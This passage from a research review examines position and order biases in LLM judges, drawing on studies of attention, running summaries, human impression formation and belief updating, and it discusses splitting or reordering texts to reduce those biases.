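Token 4's own share falls to 1/16, because none of the earlier tokens contain any of it. These are the shares in token 4 after different numbers of layers:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
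| Two, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last row adds residual connections, which carry part of a token's existing information, here half, past each layer unchanged. The last token now keeps much of its own information, and both ends of the input have a larger share than the middle.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with attention alone, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Trained models don't behave like this, and *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that residual connections can explain why. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly each input token affected the next prediction in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The influence was often U-shaped, with the first and last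 tokens mattering most. But most of their inputs were only 256 tokens long, less than a page.

Positional encodings, which represent each token's position, can make attention favor recent text. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, a token ten places back gets 37% of the weight of an equally relevant token at the current position. The more common rotary encoding (RoPE) applies a position-dependent rotation to the numbers that attention compares, and usually favors nearby tokens less strongly.

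These preferences compete with causal masking. For an ALiBi-style penalty of $m$ per token and $t$ layers, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence peaks at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

With a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens before the end of the input in a model with 32 layers and 600 in one with 64. A stronger penalty moves the peak closer to the end.

Training also matters. Wu and colleagues trained small models to find an answer in a short sequence, and accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data had put the answers at the two ends. Chowdhury found a U-shape even in untrained models. The results are compatible because Chowdhury measured how much each position could influence the output, while Wu and colleagues measured whether the model found the answer.

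### Reading in one direction or both

If causal masking causes the preference for early text, a model that reads in both directions should not have it. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch to repeat lists of 64 random nouns in any order. Two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model recalled nearly every word, but tended to begin with the first ones. So did a recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. T5, an encoder-decoder model that lets each word in the list draw on the words before and after it, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list.

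The recurrent network has no causal mask, so the effect may come from reading in one direction, which causal masking is one way to impose. But T5 differs from the other models in more than reading direction, and one comparison can't rule out those other differences as the cause.

The training task also affected which words the models recalled. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the GPT-2 and Llama models to repeat only the last few words, the models recalled the end of the list best. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped recall curve, similar to the one psychologists find in people, but the Llama model still recalled almost everything.

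### Position effects in long inputs

Lists of 64 nouns fill only a small part of a context window. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens by placing a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of a long irrelevant text. In one passage, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question was whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

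When the input filled up to half of the context window, the models were usually most accurate when the passage was at the beginning or end. In longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to or below the accuracy for passages in the middle, while accuracy for passages at the end remained high.

A novel of 121,000 tokens fills 95% of a 128,000-token window but only 12% of a 1-million-token window. If the pattern Veseli and colleagues found holds for current models, a judge with the smaller window would favour the ending, and one with the larger window would favour both the beginning and the ending. This could also change during one evaluation, because a full transcript fills more of the window with every section. But Veseli and colleagues tested much older models, and almost all of each input was irrelevant, whereas a judge has to weigh every section.

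Their results also suggest that early passages had an advantage mainly because the models found them more easily, not because the models gave them more weight after finding them. Llama-3.3-70B answered 74% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the matching retrieval question right, and 35% when it got that question wrong. When retrieval was correct, the position of the passage made much less difference.

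Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to grading in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They had GPT-4o judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Changing only the order of the source documents changed the judge's accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points, and no order was best on every dataset. The largest change was on a set of only 90 summaries, so part of it could be chance.

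### Moving one piece of evidence

Igoe and colleagues tested models on lists of ten pieces of evidence, placing one strong piece either first or in one of three later positions. The models included three of their own, all called Ibis0, which they trained from Qwen3-30B. Two of these write out a probability, one of them after reasoning, and the third is a classifier that outputs a number without writing any text. The table shows how much higher the probability was with the strong evidence first than the average for the three later positions, converted to percentage points for a probability near 50%.

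| Model | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +5.8 | 4.7 to 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +1.2 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +1.0 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | -0.2 | -1.7 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | -1.6 | -2.1 to -1.0 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | -1.6 | -2.0 to -1.2 |

The first four models gave the evidence more weight when it came earlier, GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect, and the last two gave it slightly more weight when it came later.

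The three Ibis0 models have essentially the same architecture as Qwen3-30B, including its causal mask, yet the effect ranges from almost 6 points in favour of the first place to 1.6 points against it. Causal masking alone therefore can't determine which end a model favours. Reasoning moved the result towards later places by 2.5 to 3 points, both in Qwen3-30B and in the Ibis0 models that write out a probability. An evaluator would have to measure the effect for the particular judge, prompt and reasoning setting.

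The list was also short, so the small effects in current models may not carry over to a transcript of several hundred thousand tokens.

### What happens to the opening in a running summary

Suppose the first section of the factory report cites a supplier's quotation of $4.2 million for new machines. A running summary can keep the figure and its source, or compress them into "the first section gives a source for every estimate". A later update can also overwrite them to make room for details about the other factories.

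A word limit makes compression almost unavoidable. If every chapter gets equal space in Yang and Jin's 1,000-word plot summary, the first chapter's share falls from 500 words after chapter two to 25 after chapter 40.

Early details also have to survive more rewrites. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) examines models that read a long text in chunks and rewrite a fixed-size memory after each one. It separates two kinds of failure: the model never records the relevant information, or it records the information and loses it later. In very long texts, most failures are of the second kind. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with a probability of 95%, a detail from chapter one has a 14% chance of surviving 39 rewrites, while one from chapter 35 has a 77% chance of surviving five. (The 95% is hypothetical, and a good summariser would protect the main plot better than a minor detail.)

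A model that reads chunk by chunk can also discard a fact before later text shows its importance (*MemReread*, 2026). For example, a model judging a detective novel might call the solution unfair because its summary dropped the clue in chapter two. This path dependence would occur even if the model had formed no early opinion of the book.

Repeatedly rewriting a summary seems to favour recent text, but the summary can also change too little. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise sets of five or ten documents, or sections of one document. It summarised the first one, then updated the summary after reading each of the others. They checked whether the source supported each sentence of the final summary. On all five datasets, the updated summaries were less faithful than summaries written in one go.

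On three of the datasets, the final summaries apparently contained nothing that matched some of the documents. Wan and colleagues report that the model tended either to keep its current summary, which stayed faithful to the first document, or to focus on the last document. They call this a recency bias, but keeping the current summary is closer to a primacy bias. A judge given such a summary could end up scoring mostly the opening or mostly the ending.

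For most models and datasets, summaries written in one go were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. With inputs of about 88,000 words, GPT-4o's summaries scored 84.6% for faithfulness when the most important documents came last and 62.7% when they came first. This fits the finding that early text loses its advantage in very long inputs. The models are old and the researchers did not tune their prompts much, so current models may well do better.

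### Praise without its evidence

A summary could keep a phrase such as "a well-documented report" after dropping the sources that justified it. The phrase is short and seems to describe the whole document, so later updates may well keep it. The $4.2 million estimate and its quotation are longer and concern one factory, so they may be dropped sooner. After several updates, the judge might see the praise without the evidence needed to check it.

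This mechanism is a **hypothesis**. No study described here follows an evaluative phrase and its evidence through repeated updates, but several show that models can change the tone of a text when they rewrite it:

- In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of interviews or product reviews in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. They tended to play down praise in the product reviews, so summarising doesn't always make a text sound better.
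- *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that a news summary can emphasise a more evaluative reading of an event than its source does, even on scientific and public-health topics.
- In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays on self-driving cars increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. Human revisions hardly changed either.

A direct test would start with a summary that contains both a favourable phrase and the facts behind it. The researcher would update it ten times with neutral sections and count how often the phrase survived without the facts. Repeating the test with a neutral phrase of the same length and generality would show whether praise lasts longer than other general statements, and using a critical phrase would show whether an unfavourable opening persists in the same way.

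### Remembering the opening without favouring it

A model can give early tokens a lot of attention without using what they mean. In many models, the first few tokens are "attention sinks", which attract much of the attention even when they carry little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, the preference for early words disappeared, but recall fell across the whole list of words. The attention on the first token apparently helped the models retrieve other words too.

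The first tokens in a judge's context usually belong to the instructions and rubric, not to the document. A strong bias toward the very start of the input could therefore make the judge follow the rubric more closely. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that the influence they measured translates directly into task performance.

A judge that uses the opening, or gives it extra weight, may score later sections higher or lower as a result. Even a favourable opening can lower a later section's score if that section contradicts it or falls short of the standard it set.

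An early opinion can also persist when the judge does not attend to the early text. In the rewritten-state form, the context no longer contains the first section, but it may contain a score or phrase based on that section. The position of verdicts in a transcript may also matter little. Temkit found no difference between early and late runs of biased verdicts, though its test had little chance of detecting one.

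An experimenter can measure recall of the opening separately from its effect on later scores by adding a few factual questions to the test that replaces the opening. The judge would score section three and then answer questions about section one. Correct answers, with the same section three score after a strong or a weak opening, would show that the judge can still recall the opening but that it doesn't affect the score. If the judge can't answer but the score still changes, the cause is probably something shorter than the original text, such as a phrase in the summary or an earlier score.

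## How human readers and raters differ

The order of information also affects people's judgement, so it is fairer to compare an LLM judge with a human reader than with a perfectly impartial reader. The comparison also matters because LLM judges are usually tested against human ratings, which early impressions may shape.

### First impressions of a person

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read short lists of traits to groups of people and had them describe the person they imagined. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose serious difficulties held back their abilities.

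Asch argued that the first traits set a direction and that listeners interpreted the later traits to fit it. In another experiment, the words "calm" and "strong" came after either "kind, wise, honest" or "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", and participants suggested synonyms. Their synonyms for "strong" included "fearless" and "helpful" after the kind traits, but "ruthless" and "overbearing" after the cruel ones.

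A judge reading the factory report might similarly see a missing source as an oversight after a well-sourced opening, but as one more sign of carelessness after a careless one. This would be a positive $b$ in the carry-over formula. But Asch's traits all belonged to one person, and strength arguably does mean something different in a cruel person. The chapters of a novel are more like the traits of one person than five separate factories are.

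Not everyone reacted this way. Asch read both orders to another 24 people, starting with the unfavourable traits, and 14 said their impression changed. Some of the other ten had waited for the whole list before forming an impression. The results were also less clear when a list of mostly good traits began or ended with a dubious one, "evasive". When it came last, some listeners treated it as minor or left it out of their impression, while others said it completely changed their idea of the person.

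Asch also tried something close to independent section scoring. Fifty-two people heard the first three traits as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then learned that all six described the same person. Of these, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of the 24 who heard all six traits together. Most of the 52 said they formed a new impression instead of combining the two they had. Averaging independent section scores avoids carry-over, but the result may not match how a reader would judge the whole document.

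Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the trait-order experiment for three language models, with 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the scores compared as follows:

| Model | Higher with good traits first | Higher with bad traits first | Same score |
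|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

All three models gave more weight to the traits at the end than random variation would explain, whereas Asch found that people gave more weight to the traits at the start. But when GPT-4o had to choose between the two candidates in a single prompt, it picked the one with the good traits first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. Gemini had no overall preference, and Claude refused to choose because the candidates were the same.

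GPT-4o's choices may show only how it breaks ties. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes such tie-breaking from a distortion of real preferences. The separate ratings involve no tie, so they are better evidence about a judge that scores one text at a time. But the models are old, saw all six traits at once, and replied with only a number.

### What the belief-adjustment model predicts

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. In the model, a person starts from a current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the model's central contrast effect, in which a stronger belief falls more after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence.

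A simplified version shows how this leads to recency. Let $B$ be a belief between 0 and 1. Positive evidence of strength $u$ and negative evidence of strength $v$ change it to

$$B + u(1-B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B - vB$$

respectively. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and both strengths are 0.4. If the positive evidence comes first, the belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If the negative evidence comes first, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The last piece of evidence has more influence in both cases. The gap between the two results is always $uv$, here 0.16, whatever the starting belief.

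Two pieces of positive evidence give the same result in either order, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the full model also predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. For conflicting evidence, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that people showed the predicted recency effect, which was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value. The effect persisted even in people trained for the task.

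These formulas apply to evidence for or against a claim, such as a defendant's guilt. Rating quality is more like estimating an average, because a decent section can lower a very high running score. The step-size formula from the earlier section suits quality ratings better.

The model's predictions for conflicting evidence also depend on when people give their judgement and how complex the task is. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, summarise them:

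| Task | Judgement after each item | Judgement only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Recency | Recency |

In a complex task, it is hard to remember everything until the end, so people update their opinion along the way even when nobody asks them to. This favours the latest evidence, which is freshest in memory. Length also matters, as *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* notes in a study of risky choices. Over a long series, people can become less sensitive to new evidence, so they adjust less later on, which favours the early items. When someone reviews a novel chapter by chapter, the complexity of the task would favour the ending, while its length would favour the opening.

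### Testing the timing of judgements in people

The prediction for simple tasks fits the results of *Number averaging behavior* (1970). People saw a series of numbers, guessed the average only at the end, and gave much more weight to the early numbers.

Qiao and Lagnado used a more complex task. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence from a criminal case, with either side's evidence first. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the others only after each set of four. Those who gave an estimate after every piece ended at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. The others showed no significant order effect, although the belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect for a case this complex.

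In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The order effect was no longer significant (61% against 55%), so the extra weight on late evidence may come from judging it in small steps. An incremental LLM judge also works in small steps, so if it behaved like the human participants, it would give the ending too much weight, but Yang and Jin noticed early opinions persisting.

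Qiao and Lagnado also had participants estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if they were innocent. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with a person's previous belief to give the belief they should hold next. Among people who judged every piece, the average belief did not differ significantly from this prediction at any stage. Updating by Bayes' rule can't produce an order effect when each piece of evidence keeps the same strength, so the order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed. In the running-score formulas, this change would appear in $b$, with a negative sign, and not in the step size. This reading is tentative because beliefs and predictions did differ somewhat when all the stages were taken together.

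The delay before people answer may also affect which evidence they favour. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments in which people usually favoured later items (recency) when they answered soon after the last one, but favoured earlier items (primacy) after a long enough delay. A reader who rates a novel weeks after finishing it may therefore remember it differently from one who rates it on the last page. An LLM judge has no equivalent of this delay, since the text is either still in its context or not.

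Favouring the most recent evidence can be reasonable. In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, students and academics judged an effect from an experiment and its replication, and leaned towards whichever result came last. A failed replication lowered their trust more than a failed first experiment did. A replication may be the better study, so the order of the results can be somewhat informative, unlike the order of the five factories.

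### People and GPT models on the same criminal cases

Bessis and colleagues' experiment with six criminal cases allows a direct comparison, because they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same cases that 120 people had judged in an earlier study. The people included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and members of the public in Poland. The table shows how much higher the final guilt rating was, on the scale from 1 to 10, when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first:

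| Rater | One rating at the end | Another rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Bessis and colleagues report that people and both models showed recency, but the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2. People showed it even when they gave only one rating. This finding fits the belief-adjustment model's prediction for complex tasks, but not Qiao and Lagnado's result.

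Giving a halfway rating made the order effect larger for all three. It lowered people's final rating from 4.54 to 4.00 when the exonerating evidence came last, and raised it from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating evidence did. The halfway rating seems to have increased the influence of whatever they read next. If the raters had mainly defended their first verdict, the order effect should have become smaller.

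GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings in both orders when it had already given a rating halfway through. Its average rose from 3.54 to 4.24 when the exonerating evidence came last and from 4.77 to 6.04 when it came first. Sticking to the early verdict could explain the first increase but not the second, because the early evidence in that order pointed to innocence. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern. Its average barely changed in one order (4.79 to 4.75) and rose slightly in the other (5.02 to 5.35). However, the three raters did not differ significantly in how much the halfway rating enlarged the order effect, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

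People sometimes stick to an early verdict. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acted as jurors and a tentative verdict affected the final one. So in both people and models, an early verdict can either persist or heighten the contrast with later evidence.

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) studied whether the timing of a request for a judgement affects models as it affects people. They found that many models diverge from human behaviour, with biases that are opposite according to the title, and that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors. Bessis and colleagues found a recency effect in both people and models, and a weaker one in the newer model. Differences in tasks and models may explain these conflicting results. Some of the models that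 Igoe and colleagues tested gave more weight to early evidence and others to late evidence, so it is probably too simple to say that models' biases are the opposite of people's.

### Following a story as it changes

In *LitArc-Bench*, people and models both rated literary texts one piece at a time. Eighty-one adults at a university in Beijing read some of 39 Chinese-language excerpts, each divided into seven segments. After each segment, they rated how pleasant, activated and in control they felt (valence, arousal and dominance) on a scale from 1 to 9. They were instructed not to read ahead or change earlier answers. Half of the excerpts had fewer than about 750 characters, so the task was short compared with reading a novel.

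The readers agreed only moderately. The correlation between one reader's seven ratings and the average of the other readers was typically 0.52 for valence, 0.27 for arousal and 0.33 for dominance. GPT-5.6-sol's correlations with the readers' average were higher, at 0.73, 0.61 and 0.62. This doesn't make it a better reader than a person, because personal reactions count against individual readers but are mostly removed from the average they are compared with.

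A model can also match readers by learning how stories usually go. Readers' average arousal rating, for example, rose from 5.03 in the first segment to 5.71 in the sixth. A prediction based only on the average pattern in the other 38 texts had a correlation of 0.47 with readers' ratings.

The researchers therefore looked at places where the readers' average moved at least half a point against the usual trend. The three models got the direction right for 69% to 76% of the 58 such changes in valence, 61% to 68% of the 41 in arousal, and 53% to 67% of the 43 in dominance. Guessing would get about half right, so the valence result is fairly strong and the lower dominance figures are close to chance.

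All three models followed most of the sharp changes in feeling, even with their earlier answers in context. But a model with a pull of 0.4 towards its previous answer would usually pass this test too, because its ratings would move in the right direction, though not far enough. The benchmark also has no run without the earlier answers, and it measures emotion, not quality. A reader can feel worse as a good tragedy goes on, and a judge that tracks those feelings well could still give the tragedy's opening too much credit.

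### Reviewers who learn that they were wrong

At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then change the score, but few do. At NeurIPS 2016, scores changed in only 9.8% of reviews. The reviewers may have been reluctant to change their first scores, or the replies may not have convinced them.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) separated these explanations with a randomised trial. In the trial, 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students, reviewed the same fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. The paper presented its main result in an animated chart. Half of the reviewers saw the working animation, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02 points.

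After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores. The authors hadn't caused the fault, so the reviewers had no good reason to hold it against them. Without anchoring, the second group's revised scores should match the first group's scores.

| Score | Frozen chart | After revision | Working chart from the start |
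|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The revised scores closed the whole gap on "Evaluation", which covers how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, and about three quarters of the gap on the overall score.

The overall result is still compatible with a lot of anchoring. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a random reviewer who always had the working chart gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. This chance was 0.59 before the revision and 0.50 after it (95% interval 0.40 to 0.61). Since the interval includes 0.59, most of the original difference could have survived. The Evaluation score gives better evidence against strong anchoring, because the chance fell from 0.64 to 0.49 and the upper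 end of the interval, 0.59, is below the original 0.64.

Most reviewers (39 of 54) did not change their overall score, even though the group's average ended close to where it should have been. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, whether from a reviewer or from Yang and Jin's incremental judge. Less confident reviewers may have adjusted too little. Their revised average was 5.62, against 6.15 for less confident reviewers in the other group, but each group had only 13 of them.

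LLM judges in the random-score experiment lowered their grades after seeing a low earlier score, but this doesn't show that people resist anchors better, because Liu and colleagues' reviewers learned exactly why their first score was wrong, while the models were shown a low number with no explanation. A fairer comparison would give an LLM judge the same frozen chart, then the working one.

### Halo and strictness in essay grading

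GPT-4's nearly identical scores for coherence and consistency, described earlier, looked like an extreme halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) made a more careful comparison, using 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English and 12 LLM judges, including several versions of Claude and models from Amazon, Meta and Qwen.

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli's statistical model first predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. If a judge who scores an essay above the prediction on one criterion also tends to do so on the others, the leftover correlation suggests a halo effect.

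When Sunkavalli compared LLM judges and people on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. An initial comparison had put the judges' halo effect at or above the range of trained human raters, but it compared judges' scores on the Portuguese essays with human scores on English ones, which were scored on different criteria. The audit therefore provides no credible evidence that LLM judges have a worse halo effect than trained people, although Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

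Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the judges' halo effect, so some of the effect seems to come from producing the scores together, where each can influence the next. The remaining half can't come from other scores in the same reply, and probably reflects a general impression of the essay that the judge forms anew in each call.

The judges differed from one another in strictness far more than people did. On the Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Every judge's correlation with the human scores still fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't measure strictness. On the English essays, the largest gap between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained people. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched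 measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

Strictness also changed between versions of a model, by up to 133 points. An evaluator who switches to a new version halfway through a book could mistake a change in strictness for a change in the quality of the writing. Repeated scoring would not reveal the error, since Sunkavalli found that repetition made a judge's scores more consistent but not as accurate as a trained person's.

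### When an opening predicts the rest

Some reliance on a document's opening is reasonable if documents that start well tend to continue well. Studies of "thin slices" have found that people can predict a range of outcomes from brief excerpts, mostly of nonverbal behaviour. In *The Art of Audience Engagement*, Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to transcripts of 128 scientific talks of 8 to 12 minutes. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each full transcript and, in separate calls with no memory, openings of various lengths.

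The first 1% of a talk was a weak predictor of the whole talk's rating. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation averaged 0.25 over five prompts. It rose to 0.52 with the first 5%, 0.69 with the first 10% and 0.72 with the first 20%. It was still 0.72 with the first 75%, so the middle of the talk added almost nothing to the prediction. Gemini's correlations rose more gradually.

The opening may contain most of the signs of a good talk, such as clear language and a well-chosen problem. But the full transcript includes the opening, so a judge that gave the opening too much weight would produce the same high correlation. Sixty people rated excerpts of 24 talks, but they read only the first fifth, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether the rating of the first fifth predicts a separate rating of the last fifth.

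If openings do predict later quality, the carry-over formula can show how much reliance is justified. Suppose an author's sections vary around the running score with variance $V$, and the judge's reading of a single section has an error with variance $E$. If both follow a normal distribution, the most accurate estimate of the section's quality moves the reading towards the running score by

$$b = \frac{E}{E+V}$$

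As a hypothetical example, suppose sections typically differ from the running score by 1.5 points. If the judge's error is typically 0.5 points, the best pull is 0.1. If the error is also 1.5 points, the best pull is 0.5. A judge should therefore rely more on the opening when a section is hard to assess, such as a technical argument it can't check. A missing source is easy to see, so the error and the justified pull are both close to zero.

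Pulling a later section's score towards the opening's score improves the estimate for that section, but the adjusted scores shouldn't be used to average the whole document. The average already includes the opening, so each adjusted score would count it again.

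## Dividing and reordering the text to reduce the effect

An evaluator can reduce path dependence by changing what the judge has in its context when it scores a section, or by having the judge read the sections in several orders and averaging the results. Changing the context works for almost any document, though it can cause the judge to miss faults that span sections. Averaging makes sense only when the order of the sections carries no meaning.

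### What each change removes

Earlier judgements can reach a later score in several ways, and an evaluator can close most of them separately.

Evaluating each section in a fresh context removes the judge's earlier scores and critiques. This is safer than telling the judge to ignore them, since GPT-4.1 lowered its grades despite such a warning. It is also easier than balancing the harsh and favourable verdicts in the judge's history.

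The evaluator should also remove verdicts from any summary that enters the fresh context. Yang and Jin set a precedent by supplying plot summaries for independent scoring. Neutrally worded facts can still suggest a verdict. For example, a list that gives a source for every estimate shows the judge that the opening was careful, so the summary should contain only what a reader needs to follow the later sections.

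Scoring each criterion in its own call stops the scores from influencing one another, though a general impression can still affect them all.

The evaluator can also delay the overall score until the judge has scored every section. There is then no running score that could influence later ones, and a fixed rule sets the weight of each section. Order effects in the six criminal cases were larger after halfway ratings, which is another reason to wait.

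### How large a section should be

Models missed translation errors in Domhan and Zhu's longer inputs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also ranked translation systems less accurately on those inputs. When the judge graded one sentence at a time, with the whole document in view, the passages it flagged in long documents overlapped more with those human annotators had marked, which suggests that many of the extra errors it flagged were real.

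Fine-tuning can achieve the same result as dividing the task. Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths. Its error counts and ranking accuracy then stayed steady on long inputs, although it flagged fewer errors than the other methods on the shorter ones. Putting five examples of the right length in the prompt helped much less. The fine-tuning result supports their suspicion that the models had partly been keeping their replies short. A current model may no longer do this, and an evaluator can check by giving it the same text whole and in pieces.

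If the problem is the amount of text, marking the sections more clearly won't solve it. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models' understanding of 40 novels. When a task concerned only the first part of a novel, deleting the rest improved the results, especially when that part was short and the novel was long. Putting each chapter in a separate message, with nothing deleted, made little consistent difference.

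Judgements don't always become less accurate as texts get longer. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each part of their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, into four groups by length and compared the accuracy of four judges across the groups. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. For the other set of reports, accuracy was higher in the second-shortest group than in the shortest or longest. It did not fall for creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. Longer texts may also differ in subject and difficulty, so these comparisons, unlike Domhan and Zhu's, can't isolate the effect of length.

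Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to think about the trade-off. They divide the losses of a chunked procedure into three parts. Some information disappears because no single chunk contains it, the model makes mistakes within chunks, and the final step may combine the partial results badly. The share of the ideal score that survives is the product

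$$\rho = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{model}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}}$$

Suppose a judge that reads a whole report in one pass achieves 70% of the ideal score. If dividing the report loses 10%, mistakes within sections lose another 10%, and combining the scores loses 5%, then judging it section by section achieves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. Dividing a detective novel might lose 40%, which would lower the result to about 51%.

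Xu and colleagues tested splitting inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunking made little difference when the task was to look up a value. It improved question answering, summarisation and finding a particular number in a long list. It worsened results when the model had to work out which character's name was missing from a script, because the clues were spread over many chunks. Repeating 1,000 tokens at the chunk boundaries gave one model mixed and mostly marginal gains. The best chunk size depended on the model, ranging from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens for one set of questions and from 4,000 to 16,000 for summaries.

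None of these tasks was grading and the models are old, so the sizes are only a starting point. The method for finding them may be more useful. Xu and colleagues tried each size on five documents and picked the best. In four of six cases, that size scored as well as the best one from a full search, and in the other two it came within 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pilot for a judge would need more than five documents, because five give only ten pairs for checking whether the judge and human readers rank documents the same way.

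For an incremental judge, the section size also changes how much the opening counts. With a constant step of 0.1, the first half of a text in $n$ equal sections has a final weight of $0.9^{n/2}$:

| Number of sections | Weight of the first half of the text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 40 | 12% |

The same judge would therefore favour the beginning of a report split into four large sections, but the end of the same report split into 40 small ones. With larger sections, the judge also rewrites the carried state fewer times. This may be why larger chunks substantially improved the summaries that Claude 2 updated incrementally in *BooookScore*, but did not improve summaries made by merging.

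When sections are scored independently, their boundaries affect a plain average of the scores, because splitting one chapter into two doubles its weight. Weighting each score by the length of its section avoids this.

### Separate calls for separate criteria

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that scoring one criterion per call, rather than the whole rubric in a single call, made little difference to accuracy. Three fast, low-priced judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored the same texts both ways. The texts came from nine sets with human labels, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

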